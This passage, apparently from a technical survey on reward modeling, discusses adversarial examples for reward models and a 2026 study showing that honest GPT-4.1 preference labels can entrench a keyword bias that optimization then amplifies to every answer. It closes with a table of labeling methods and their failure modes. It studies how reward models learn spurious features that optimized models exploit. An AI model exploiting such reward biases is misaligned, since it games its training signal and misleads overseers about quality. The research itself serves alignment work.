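Gwern's experience with music was less encouraging. When he labeled bad tunes, he only got near-duplicates of them. He suspected that his reward model needed too many examples to learn the subtle qualities he cared about, and he later took OpenAI's better results with larger models as support for this. Bukharin and colleagues similarly found that adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, which they blame on the lack of variety in those pairs. Labeling a hundred near-duplicates may improve a reward model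 little more than labeling one. Unlike Gwern's search, Bukharin's search for adversarial examples did eventually fail, perhaps because the reward models could generalize better from each correction.

### Honest labels that entrench a bias

A reward model can learn something false even from a judge who always picks the better answer. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to give either good answers that mention "AI", whether or not it is relevant, or poor answers that don't. They sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and trained a reward model to prefer the best to the worst.

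When GPT-4.1 compared two similar answers, it preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41.2% of the training pairs, only the preferred answer contained the keyword, while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. The reward model learned to score answers with the keyword higher, and did so in 76.9% of similar pairs. Training the language model on this reward raised the share of its answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%. GPT-4.1 also judged the answers to be better than before.

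People surveyed gave nearly the same pattern of labels (36.1% against 1.3%), so the pattern isn't specific to GPT-4.1. If the preferred answer is better by 1 in accuracy and also has 1 more of the keyword, the difference is $(1, 1)$, and the update from a correct label raises both weights equally. The reward model can learn which feature mattered only from pairs whose answers differ by unequal amounts in the two features.

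Changing the evaluator didn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues used four independent reward models to choose among the biased model's answers. All four scored answers without the keyword higher when the content was similar, yet the share of chosen answers with the keyword still rose as the number of candidates grew. The reward models were selecting for quality, and the better answers were more likely to contain the keyword. When the researchers removed this link, the amplification disappeared.

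They also repeated the process for five rounds, with GPT-4.1 labeling new answers from the best optimized model each time. This is close to the full loop with outside labels. In each round they trained a new reward model on all the data so far and used it to train the original language model again. The keyword still took over in the first three rounds. By the fifth it spread much less, because almost every new answer contained it and the new pairs no longer favored it, but the answers also improved more slowly.

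Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. The link can matter even if it is uncommon, because when they mixed biased pairs into a standard dataset, 5% was enough to cause amplification. A confident tone could plausibly spread this way if a model hedges mostly when it doesn't know the answer. People would then be right to prefer its confident answers, and the reward model would learn to reward confidence itself.

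The table compares the sources of labels, with the self-label for reference.

| Method | Source of the label | Label on a high-scoring example | Main way the label can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-labeling loop | The raised score | Good | The example lies in a blind spot |
| GANs and JEM | A rule | Fake | Few real examples to balance the fakes |
| VICE | A rule | Failure | The robot has started to succeed |
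| VICE-RAQ | A rule and a person | Failure, unless the person confirms success | Too few questions to find the real successes |
| REFORM | The model that wrote the answer | Bad, if the "bad" model wrote it | The reward model also steered the writer |
| Adv-RM | A second reward model | Rejected, if the second model scores it very low | Both reward models share the error |
| Virtual adversarial training | The prediction before the climb | Unchanged | The starting prediction was wrong, or the truth changed |
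| ReQueST | A person, simulated in the tests | The person's judgment | The person shares the evaluator's bias |
| Repeated rounds in *Alignment Tampering* | GPT-4.1 | Preferred, if it is the best of four | A bias goes together with real quality |
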